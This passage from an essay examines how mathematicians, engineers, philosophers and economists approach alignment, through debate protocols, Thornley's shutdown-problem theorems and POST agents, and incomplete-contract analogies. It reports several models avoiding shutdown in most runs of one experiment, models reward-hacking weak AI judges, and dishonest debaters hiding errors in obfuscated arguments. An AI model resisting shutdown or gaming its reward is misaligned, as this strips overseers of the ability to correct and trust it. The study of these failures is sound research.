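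If the newcomer arrives after four years, starting in theory gives 4 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 92 over ten years, and starting in empirical work gives 4 × 7 + 6 × 12 = 100. If the newcomer takes eight years to arrive, starting in theory is better, by 84 to 80. It is also better, by 42 to 40, if the newcomer arrives after four years but only the first five years matter. Someone who expects AI to make human research obsolete soon therefore has reason to follow today's shortages.

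Another reply to the objection was that nobody can predict shortages, since the community had wanted web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff. On this view, people with broad skills should stay flexible and fill the most urgent gap. A further reply was to compare yourself with the whole world, as a stand-in for the community's future members. In his article, Todd similarly expects a growing community to become more like the general population, which favours skills that are rare in that population, even if they are common among current members.

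A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* proposed a model that would project which skills a larger community would need and which it would attract. Under this model, someone equally suited to AI safety and biological risk might choose AI, because universities produce roughly as many biologists as mathematicians and computer scientists, while the commenter thought the community would need five to ten times as many people on AI. Another reader suggested testing such a model by checking whether it would have predicted past changes in career advice, but the discussion doesn't include such a test.

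### Whether the conditions hold in alignment

Todd names three conditions that make comparative advantage important: roles that complement each other or have diminishing returns, people who respond to one another's choices, and skills that poorly match the community's needs. He thought all three held in the effective altruism movement, but in alignment the case for each is weaker or unproven.

Returns diminish in some fields, such as agent foundations, which has so few salaried posts that one more appointment could leave much less for the next person to do. They may diminish less in larger agendas. One critic of D_M_x argued that going from 99 to 100 people in a role hardly changes the value of the next one, so people in a large community can do whatever has most impact at the margin. Todd was unsure how far comparative advantage matters in large groups. In the example, one post of each kind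 is better than two empirical posts only if being the second empirical researcher rather than the first would cut the engineer's value by more than half. That might be true in a small team, but it is hard to believe of a group of a hundred.

The critic is right that in a large field nobody has to know the other researchers individually. But people who follow the marginal rule will still sort themselves by comparative advantage, if they have the values right. As more people take up empirical work, the value of another empirical result falls relative to theory. When the ratio drops below 4/3, mathematicians like the one in the example start to move to theory, while the engineers stay until it drops below 1/2. In a market, prices would tell them when to move. Wentworth gives the general rule in these terms: choose the option whose price in the system as a whole is highest compared with what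 it costs you to produce. (This assumes that one person's output doesn't depend on another's, and usually that returns do not increase.)

Alignment research has no such price. Salaries and grants reflect what companies and funders want, and researchers otherwise have to rely on their own estimates of v, which differ widely. Todd warns that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably ignore one another's choices. Respondents to AE Studio's survey accurately predicted the community's ranking of research directions, so information about opinions seems to spread well. The survey did not ask whether they would change agenda because someone else had filled a gap. Company engineers who never compared agendas won't respond to other people's choices at all.

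The remaining condition is a mismatch between skills and needs. In 2018, Todd had the impression that software engineering, mathematics and philosophy were relatively common skills among effective altruists, and hoped that a survey would soon check this. Identifying a mismatch in alignment would require knowing how many people could do each kind of work, how well they could do it, and how many posts there are. There isn't even a published table of researchers' degrees and agendas, so a mathematician can't tell how she would rank among candidates for a theory post, and would learn more by applying.

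## Mathematicians and engineers: how training frames the problem

In the Roy model, training mostly changes how many results a researcher can produce. Training may also change what the researcher counts as a result. Mathematicians learn to ask for exact definitions and to treat a question as open until they have settled every case, while engineers who train neural networks learn to ask what went wrong, how often, and whether a change made it rarer. A mathematician and an engineer could therefore read the same proposal for supervising AI and disagree about what work remains.

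People pick up some of these standards by reading. In *Which ML skills are useful for finding a new AIS research agenda?*, a forum question, a software engineer who had spent about 13 days on machine learning and mathematics asked what to learn to judge alignment agendas or invent one. One reply recommended machine learning papers, which concentrate on proving that a method makes progress and gradually give the reader an experimenter's sense of which strategies tend to work. Another recommended probabilistic graphical models (diagrams of which quantities depend on which), because they help with both RLHF and research on AI systems' incentives. Using the same notation for both agendas makes their similarities easier to see.

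Debate, a scalable oversight method, has attracted both theorists and experimenters, so it shows how their standards differ within a single agenda.

### From a human judge to a complexity class

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

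Before testing the game, Irving and colleagues asked how hard a question the judge could settle with the debaters' help. To get a precise answer, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, so with H as the judge, each form of supervision corresponds to a class of problems.

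A judge working alone can settle the problems in P, those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With one adviser, the judge can settle the problems in NP, because the adviser supplies a solution and the judge only has to check it. For example, a very large sudoku might take years to solve, but checking a completed grid is easy.

Some claims lack evidence that is this easy to check. If an adviser claims that a certain move wins a game of Go, the judge needs to know that every possible reply fails. An opponent can help by looking for a reply that succeeds. The adviser can then point out any flaw in that reply, and so on. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question (again, no faster than a fixed power), two debaters who play perfectly let the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long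 it takes.

| Help for the judge | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One adviser, who supplies x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An adviser, and a critic who replies with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters with many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Here q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x such that", and ∀y means "for every y".

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how little the judge has to do. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether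 it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test instead of a million. If Alice had given correct figures throughout, Bob would have had no error to pick.

The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and it lets the theorist choose a judge that suits the problem. Irving and colleagues called the complexity classes "analogies only" and did not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues took the result as a sign that weak supervision need not limit what people can safely get from AI. They also ran a small experiment with a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. When two agents competed to choose which pixels it saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

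This framing turns a vague worry about whether people can supervise systems smarter than themselves into a question about which problems a limited judge can decide. Complexity theorists count it as progress on such a question to cover more problems, weaken an assumption, or prove that no method could do better. The paper does not show that its three authors framed the problem this way because of their degrees. Their employer's main business is not an obvious explanation either, since all three worked at OpenAI, which trains models.

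### Repairs and limits

An experiment showed why the assumption of unlimited computing power mattered. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes kept finding flaws in the rules and fixing them until she reached one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that was false even though neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could answer that a real flaw ought to be easy to point out.

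Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes discovered it as an engineer would, by repeatedly finding failures and fixing them, but much of the later work on it has been theorems. The first of these responses was doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win but has to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. This gives up debate's main attraction, that the judge only needs to follow one line of the argument.

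*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored the short debate by changing the players' jobs. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, she can't show that Bob's estimates are wrong either, so hiding it doesn't help her. However, an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Some true claims have no such argument, and the protocol rejects them.

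An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one claim is, given others) instead of the probability of each claim on its own. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. A slightly wrong definition can make a theorem false, while an experimental result may still hold if the measured effect is large.

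The same three then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). It lets Bob either object that Alice's argument is too delicate or choose one of her smaller claims to dispute. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. By checking one of the 66 at random, Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him reject that argument as too delicate.

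Li and colleagues measure how delicate an argument is with ρ, a number from the branch of complexity theory that studies how many queries an algorithm must make. For the 66 papers, ρ is 4. If Alice has to break down each disputed claim in the same way through d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would catch a lie 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³, or 970,299, claims.

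They also prove that, apart from a constant factor, no protocol can need fewer questions if it can only put questions to the judge and see the answers. For a complexity theorist, a method that matches a proven limit nearly settles the problem, and the next step is to change the assumptions, perhaps by using some structure in how people make judgements. An engineer would probably want to know whether real arguments about software or medicine have a ρ anywhere near 4, which the proof doesn't establish.

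*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater, so a single AI system has to convince a weak judge. Complexity theorists already knew this could work in principle. A 1992 theorem shows that one adviser with unlimited computing power can help a judge settle any problem in PSPACE if the judge can ask a series of random questions. The NP limit in the table applies to an adviser who hands over evidence without facing such questions.

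### A failure, a baseline, a fix and a test

Experimenters have approached debate differently. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) start with reward hacking, a failure they can measure. When an AI judge gives out the rewards during training, a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so that its rewards go up while its answers get worse.

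The Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, since the method is meant for tasks where nobody has an answer key.

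The baseline's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

In early runs, this fix failed because the critic's replies grew longer and longer, and the judge, which favoured long answers, sided with the critic on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from making more detailed points. Nothing in the 2018 theorem suggests that such a limit might be necessary, because the theorem assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem, whereas the team had to work around the judge they had.

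The difference in standards is clearest in how people interpret a null result. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a law. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and they suggest using a single critique, which takes less compute.

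An answer followed by one critique is only the third row of the table, and the theorem's power comes from the many turns in the fourth. Irving, speaking about current models in general, told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy collapses after a few turns of debate, and he concludes that experiments on them haven't yet reached the conditions he cares about. So an engineer can conclude that the extra turns are unnecessary, while a theorist can conclude that the models are still too weak for the test. The evidence so far is compatible with both views. Kenton and colleagues found that when they weakened the judge further, an extra round of debate made up for it, so the value of extra turns may depend on how much weaker the judge is than the debaters.

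Researchers who draw on psychology see a different problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ask whether debate can overcome what judges already believe. The theorem leaves out such beliefs because its judge is an algorithm. They ran five experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single adviser did not help. Judges chose between two answers, so 57.6% is not far above guessing, but the experiment was designed so that about half of them would start with a false belief about the subject. Results with AI judges were mixed.

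Experimenters have also tested the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found some support for it. Models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although they sometimes produced better arguments for the side they didn't believe. Carro and colleagues found a less encouraging result when panels of similar judges discussed a case. Judges in the minority who were right abandoned their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. This result concerns persuasion among judges, so it is only indirect evidence about debaters.

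Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on both the prover-estimator theorem and the Google DeepMind experiment. "Theorist" and "engineer" therefore describe ways of working on a problem, and one person can use both.

### Careers that fit, and careers that don't

Some careers fit the common claim. Ramana Kumar, for example, moved from formal verification towards agent foundations. Li and Xun, at the University of Texas at Austin, applied a concept from complexity theory to debate, but their affiliation doesn't show what they first studied.

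If mathematicians went into agent foundations, Neel Nanda would have been a likely candidate, but he went into interpretability. He writes in *About Me* that he graduated from Cambridge in 2020 with a degree in pure mathematics and did internships at trading firms. He then spent a year exploring AI safety through internships at three research groups, and went on to work on interpretability at Anthropic. He now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

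80,000 Hours helped introduce him to the field by putting him in touch with people who did technical safety research when he was deciding between finance and a master's degree. In a later interview with the organization, he attributed his early success mostly to luck, including having entered interpretability at the right time. Luck explains his success better than it explains his choice of subject, but graduates do choose among the agendas that are growing when they arrive.

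Daniel Murfet is harder to classify. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he says he was a professional mathematician until recently, working on algebraic geometry, logic and mathematical physics at the University of Melbourne. In early 2025 he left academia to direct research at Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Timaeus describes its approach as "full stack", running from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments.

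Murfet applied his background in geometry to alignment research. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study the many parameter settings that give equally good results in a network. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by a × b, where a and b are adjustable numbers. If the right output is always zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form two lines that cross. The crossing point is a singularity, where the shape is not smooth.

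If a and b can each take any value from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of all settings bring a × b within 0.01 of zero. If the model multiplied its input by a alone and ignored b, the perfect settings would form a single line and the figure would be 1%. Two crossing lines give far more than twice as many nearly perfect settings as one line because the region of nearly perfect settings widens near the crossing. Singular learning theory studies the same effect in models with many more parameters, where the shape of the set of perfect settings influences which solution a network learns.

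Murfet's geometry degree was not enough for him to see this. When he first came across the main book on the subject years earlier, he could make little of it because he knew little about statistics or machine learning. He needed to learn some of a second field before he could use his geometry.

Irving has done theoretical work on debate, but he also helped establish RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind and led teams that built early language models. Working with models made him *more* interested in theory. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving took this as a reason not to rely on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Another engineer might have concluded that the team needed more varied training data. Irving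 thinks AI companies trust experiments because they have seen them work so often, so similar experience can lead people to different conclusions about method.

Careers also depend on whether anyone has stated a problem that a newcomer can work on. When the University of Sydney hosted a programme on the mathematics of AI safety in November 2025, with Murfet as one of the organisers, it said that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked "a clear entry point". One of the programme's main aims was to set out guiding questions. The supply of jobs also matters. In 2026, Irving, Murfet and others founded Resolution, which combines theory with experiments and aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It has since received a grant of up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Theory has so few salaried posts that filling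 even half of Resolution's planned ones with theorists could greatly increase the number open to mathematicians, even if mathematicians themselves did not change.

### Whether mathematicians take their subject with them

Murfet's career suggests a weaker version of the common claim. Training may be a poor predictor of which agenda people join but a better predictor of what they regard as a finished piece of work once they are there, such as a theorem, a full account of a mechanism, or a measured improvement over a baseline. Li and Kenton both work on debate, so a table of degrees and agendas would group them together and would not show the difference between Li's lower bound and Kenton's word limit.

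Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", by which they mean that proofs help to show which directions are promising. Although the line sounds like mathematicians bringing their standards into a new field, the founders plan to test their theories by experiment, because any proof about a simplified model leaves room for doubt.

Nanda's team has aimed to recover the algorithms inside a network, the kind of complete explanation that might appeal to a mathematician. Yet he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe finds a concept without explaining how the network computes it. If Nanda brought a preference for complete explanations from his degree, experience seems to have weakened it.

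The hypothesis is also too easy to confirm in hindsight, because almost any careful work can look mathematical once we know that the person who did it studied mathematics. A fair test would take all the papers from one agenda, remove the names, and ask raters to record whether each contains a theorem, an account of a mechanism, or a comparison with a baseline. The researchers would look up what the authors had studied only after the rating was finished. They would also need to measure how much knowing someone's degree improves guesses about their style or agenda over chance, since with three styles and about 70 agendas, the style is much easier to guess.

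Even a clear result would have more than one possible explanation. Mathematicians might prefer proofs, or a team might give the proofs to whoever has the mathematics degree. Some mentors also select applicants for mathematical skill, which could produce the same pattern.

Hand-picked examples of careers can't show how common these patterns are. If 90 of every 100 mathematicians in alignment worked on theory, the other 10 would still include plenty of people like Nanda. Well-known researchers are an especially poor sample because people remember them for unusual success.

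It would also help to make predictions before the results are known. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported in 2026 that Tsimerman is leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He won the Fields Medal for helping to prove a conjecture that connects geometry and number theory. If training determines a researcher's agenda, he should end up working on something close to pure theory, whereas if it determines their style, he could join almost any project there and his papers should still contain theorems.

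## Philosophers and economists: imported problems and imported tools

People often say that philosophers work on human values and decision theory, and economists on incentives. Some of these researchers do bring a problem from their original field, such as whether people could wrong a machine. Others bring only tools, which they apply to a problem that alignment researchers had already posed.

### From population ethics to the off switch

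Elliott Thornley wrote his doctoral thesis at Oxford on population axiology, which asks how to rank possible populations that differ in size and in how well people's lives go, according to the Open-Oxford-Cambridge Doctoral Training Partnership's page on him. His University of Oxford page lists a 2023 fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Thornley later wrote on a forum profile that his work had mostly been about future generations and would now mostly be about AI. Because the fellowship came just before this change, a funder's interest in philosophers may explain his move as well as his training does.

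Thornley's main subject is the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley didn't bring this problem with him from philosophy, since Nate Soares and colleagues had posed a broader version in 2015. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why the problem is hard.

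In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks one step ahead, has consistent preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, wants better chances of getting what it prefers, and has nothing against interfering as such. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to prevent one. If the agent prefers to keep running, it will try to prevent a press, because doing so raises its chance of running from 50% to 90%. If it prefers to shut down, it will try to cause a press.

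An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack one. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Such an agent lacks a preference only when two outcomes tie exactly, and any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

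The third theorem shows that an agent that is ever willing to accept less now for more later will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Making agents impatient isn't a good solution, because an agent with no patience would be almost useless.

Thornley's proofs cover more kinds of agent than Soares and colleagues' proofs do. An agent that leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of Thornley's assumptions, so he could check whether engineers could safely train an agent to violate each one.

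### Dropping completeness

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. His rule, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), lets the agent prefer one run to another only if both end at the same time. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would choose it every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

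He compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single score for each flavour can produce this pattern, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, although one mint scores higher than the other.

A footnote notes that POST resembles a view in population ethics that ranks populations only against others of the same size. This is the closest link between Thornley's thesis subject and his alignment work, although the resemblance doesn't show where the idea came from. Others also came to use incomplete preferences. Thornley contrasts his definition with the one John Wentworth used in 2019, in which an agent without a preference keeps whatever it has. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,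 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies incomplete preferences to shutdown, using a game in which an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences.

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. The ice cream eater might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up without the chips. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because it makes a choice depend on the past. Thornley argues that the charge of irrationality doesn't matter to a designer, who only needs the behaviour to be possible. His training gave him the objection and the reply, but he had to set aside the debate's usual question of what a rational agent would do.

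An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that the real world offers gambles in which every option could lead to a run of any length. He proves that POST, with some further assumptions, makes the agent compare its options by adding up the score for each length and ignoring how likely each length is. In this invented example, interfering with the button costs one point but makes a long run more likely:

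| Action | Chance of a long run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Interfere | 90% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An agent that maximises its expected score interferes with the button, but a POST agent leaves it alone and behaves as a person might if they were certain that they could not change when they would die.

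### What the engineers had to find out

Thornley wrote in 2024 that philosophers could supply conditions and proofs and "ally with machine learning engineers" to design the training, but he proposed the reward function himself. Standard reinforcement learning problems always have a best strategy that involves no randomness, so an agent trained on them may end up with complete preferences. His reward function gives the agent less reward for repeating a run length, and the agent cannot see which lengths it has already chosen.

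The agent plays the same small grid many times and collects coins. It can step on a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value c, the reward in round i is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In round three, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so it has to choose at random each time. Dividing by m removes the advantage long runs would otherwise have because they allow time to collect more coins.

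In the first experiments, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained very simple agents that each learned a single grid (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*). They proved that the best strategy under the reward they used is perfectly useful (it collects everything available for the chosen length) and perfectly neutral between lengths.

The proof couldn't show whether a neural network would learn that strategy or apply it to new grids. The method might also need too much data, because the agent has to replay each grid many times. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using 976 training grids and 200 test grids of different designs. Depending on the training algorithm, the agents scored 0.74 or 0.75 out of 1 for usefulness and 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality. They were 11% or 18% more useful on the new grids than agents trained with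 an ordinary reward. The theorem doesn't predict this improvement. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random made the agents less likely to memorise the training grids.

An updated account, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds a harder test with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were trained on prompts with guaranteed outcomes, then tested on gambles like the one in the table. Before training, Qwen's average probability of interfering was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training roughly halved both, to 0.30 and 0.23, but under Thornley's theory they should be zero. Llama also began to avoid affecting its shutdown time even when doing so would have raised its score for every length, a mistake that Qwen didn't make.

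Cullen's email address is at Oxford's engineering department, and her co-authors include people at University College London and Imperial College London. The work clearly needed people who could train networks, though these affiliations don't show what anyone studied. A decision theorist working alone could have proved that the ideal strategy exists without learning how far real models fall short of it.

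### Whether the theorem fits the problem

An imported tool may fit its original problem better than the new one. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), David Thorstad, also a philosopher, makes this kind of objection to the first theorem. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything, but a request can change what the agent does. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes has a second reason to comply.

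Thornley had partly anticipated this, arguing that nobody knows how to train an agent to reliably dislike manipulating the button, because manipulation is a complicated concept and nobody can check what a network has learned. Thornley and colleagues also discuss an older proposal in which the agent treats a shutdown request as evidence about its goal. They object that the agent would first need the goal of doing what its user wants, and that instilling this goal is most of the alignment problem. Thorstad replies that an agent well short of perfect alignment can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

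They disagree mainly about how much concern for human requests ordinary training produces. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad thinks these results give little reason to expect resistance when a catastrophe is at stake. But because nothing worse could happen in the experiment than leaving the problems unfinished, the results give equally little reason to rule it out.

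His other objection is that neutrality makes an agent collect less. If an agent can collect a coin worth 1 in a short run, or press the delay button and also collect one worth 99, an ordinary agent always gets 100, while a perfectly neutral one presses the button half the time and averages 50.5. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay tax because they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. They chose it because an agent that always took the longer run might resist shutdown.

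Thornley and Thorstad can easily read each other's proofs but still disagree about whether the problem is serious enough to justify the resources spent on it. Their shared discipline may explain why they argue about assumptions and conditional preferences, but it doesn't predict which side either takes.

### Philosophers and the character of models

Amanda Askell is closer to the common picture of a philosopher who works on values. She has a BPhil in philosophy from Oxford and wrote her doctoral thesis at New York University on infinite ethics, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*. Infinite ethics asks how to compare outcomes that affect infinitely many people. She then worked at OpenAI on responsible AI development, cooperation and debate.

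She is now head of personality alignment at Anthropic, where she works on the constitution for its model Claude. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, describe the constitution as a 20,000-word account of the model's values, character and ethical framework. Anthropic uses it in supervised learning and reinforcement learning, so what she writes directly affects the model.

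The writer of such a document has to state principles clearly enough for a model to apply them in situations nobody listed. Philosophers practise this, but so do lawyers and theologians. The fifteen outside contributors who helped review the constitution included two Catholic clergymen, one of whom has a master's degree in computer science and mathematics (Willison, 2026). To measure what Askell's training contributed, Anthropic would have to train similar models on documents by people from different disciplines and compare the models' behaviour. Her career shows more clearly that a philosophical education can lead to more than one agenda, since she worked on debate before character.

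Another philosopher, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and has a research post at Google DeepMind. PhilPeople's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* describes research that uses arguments, and sometimes formal methods or simulations, to study the social and philosophical effects of AI. This is broader than alignment, so counting every philosopher at an AI company as an alignment researcher would overstate how many philosophers work on alignment.

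Philosophers did bring with them the problem of AI systems' moral status, meaning whether the systems' interests matter for their own sake. Askell discussed the welfare of models in a public question session in December 2025, according to TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare* (2025). The question also affects technical work. Thornley acknowledges in a footnote that shutting down one AI system and creating another to serve people's new wishes raises ethical issues. If AI systems' interests do matter, an engineer who trains one to be neutral about its own shutdown may solve the safety problem and still do something wrong.

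### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which one person hires another whose interests differ. A contract that specified the right action in every possible situation would solve it, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that real contracts almost never do this. They compare the gaps in contracts to the difference between the reward a designer writes down and what people value. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates this analogy between a misspecified reward and an incomplete contract.

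The multitask problem, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991, is a standard example of what goes wrong. Suppose a programmer divides her time between making software pass its tests, which her employer can count, and making it secure, which is much harder to measure. If she spends t hours on tests and s on security, her work is worth √t + √s to the employer. On a fixed salary, she is content to work 8 hours and divide them as the employer asks. With a bonus, she works 9 hours but divides them to earn the largest bonus.

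| Pay | Hours on tests | Hours on security | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Bonus for tests only | 9 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Bonus for both, with security at half weight | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4.02 |
| Bonus for both, equally weighted | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.24 |

A bonus for tests alone makes the programmer work longer but leaves the employer with less. Rewarding security at even half its true value recovers most of that loss. If the employer can't measure security at all, the fixed salary is better than any bonus for tests.

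The diagnosis applies well to AI. A model rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to write secure code, and may learn to pass the tests by cheating. The remedy, a fixed salary, is harder to apply. It works for a programmer who will do a reasonable job anyway, but a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same whatever it does. The closest equivalent is to start with a model that already behaves fairly well and limit how far the reward can change it. Accuracy fell in the baseline of Google DeepMind's debate experiment, which suggests why this might help.

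Training also differs from a bonus because it changes the model itself. A programmer can go back to working on security if the employer cancels the bonus, but a model may keep cutting corners after the rewards stop.

When people make contracts with each other, courts and customs fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that could use those outside rules to interpret an incomplete instruction, as people do. Claude's constitution is a similar attempt. Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss it the way lawyers approach a document that can't cover every case, drawing an analogy with constitutional law and considering the question of fidelity to the text.

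### Economic tools without economists

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, wrote the paper on contracts, so it doesn't show that economists work on technical alignment. Thornley has also borrowed from economics. The Future of Life Institute's page *Elliott Thornley* describes his plan to use a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin to make AI systems averse to risk.

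Rabin considered someone who, however rich they were, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If this person maximises expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so Rabin concluded that expected utility is a poor explanation of why people refuse small bets. Thornley wants AI systems to have the extreme caution that people lack. If slight caution about small risks implies extreme caution about large ones, a system could take the risks that ordinary work requires but refuse to gamble on taking over the world.

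In this case the tool may suit its new problem better than its old one, because engineers can try to build an agent that fits the theory, while economists have to explain how people already behave. The plan still depends on the training working, because a system as inconsistent about risk as people are could refuse small bets and accept an enormous one.

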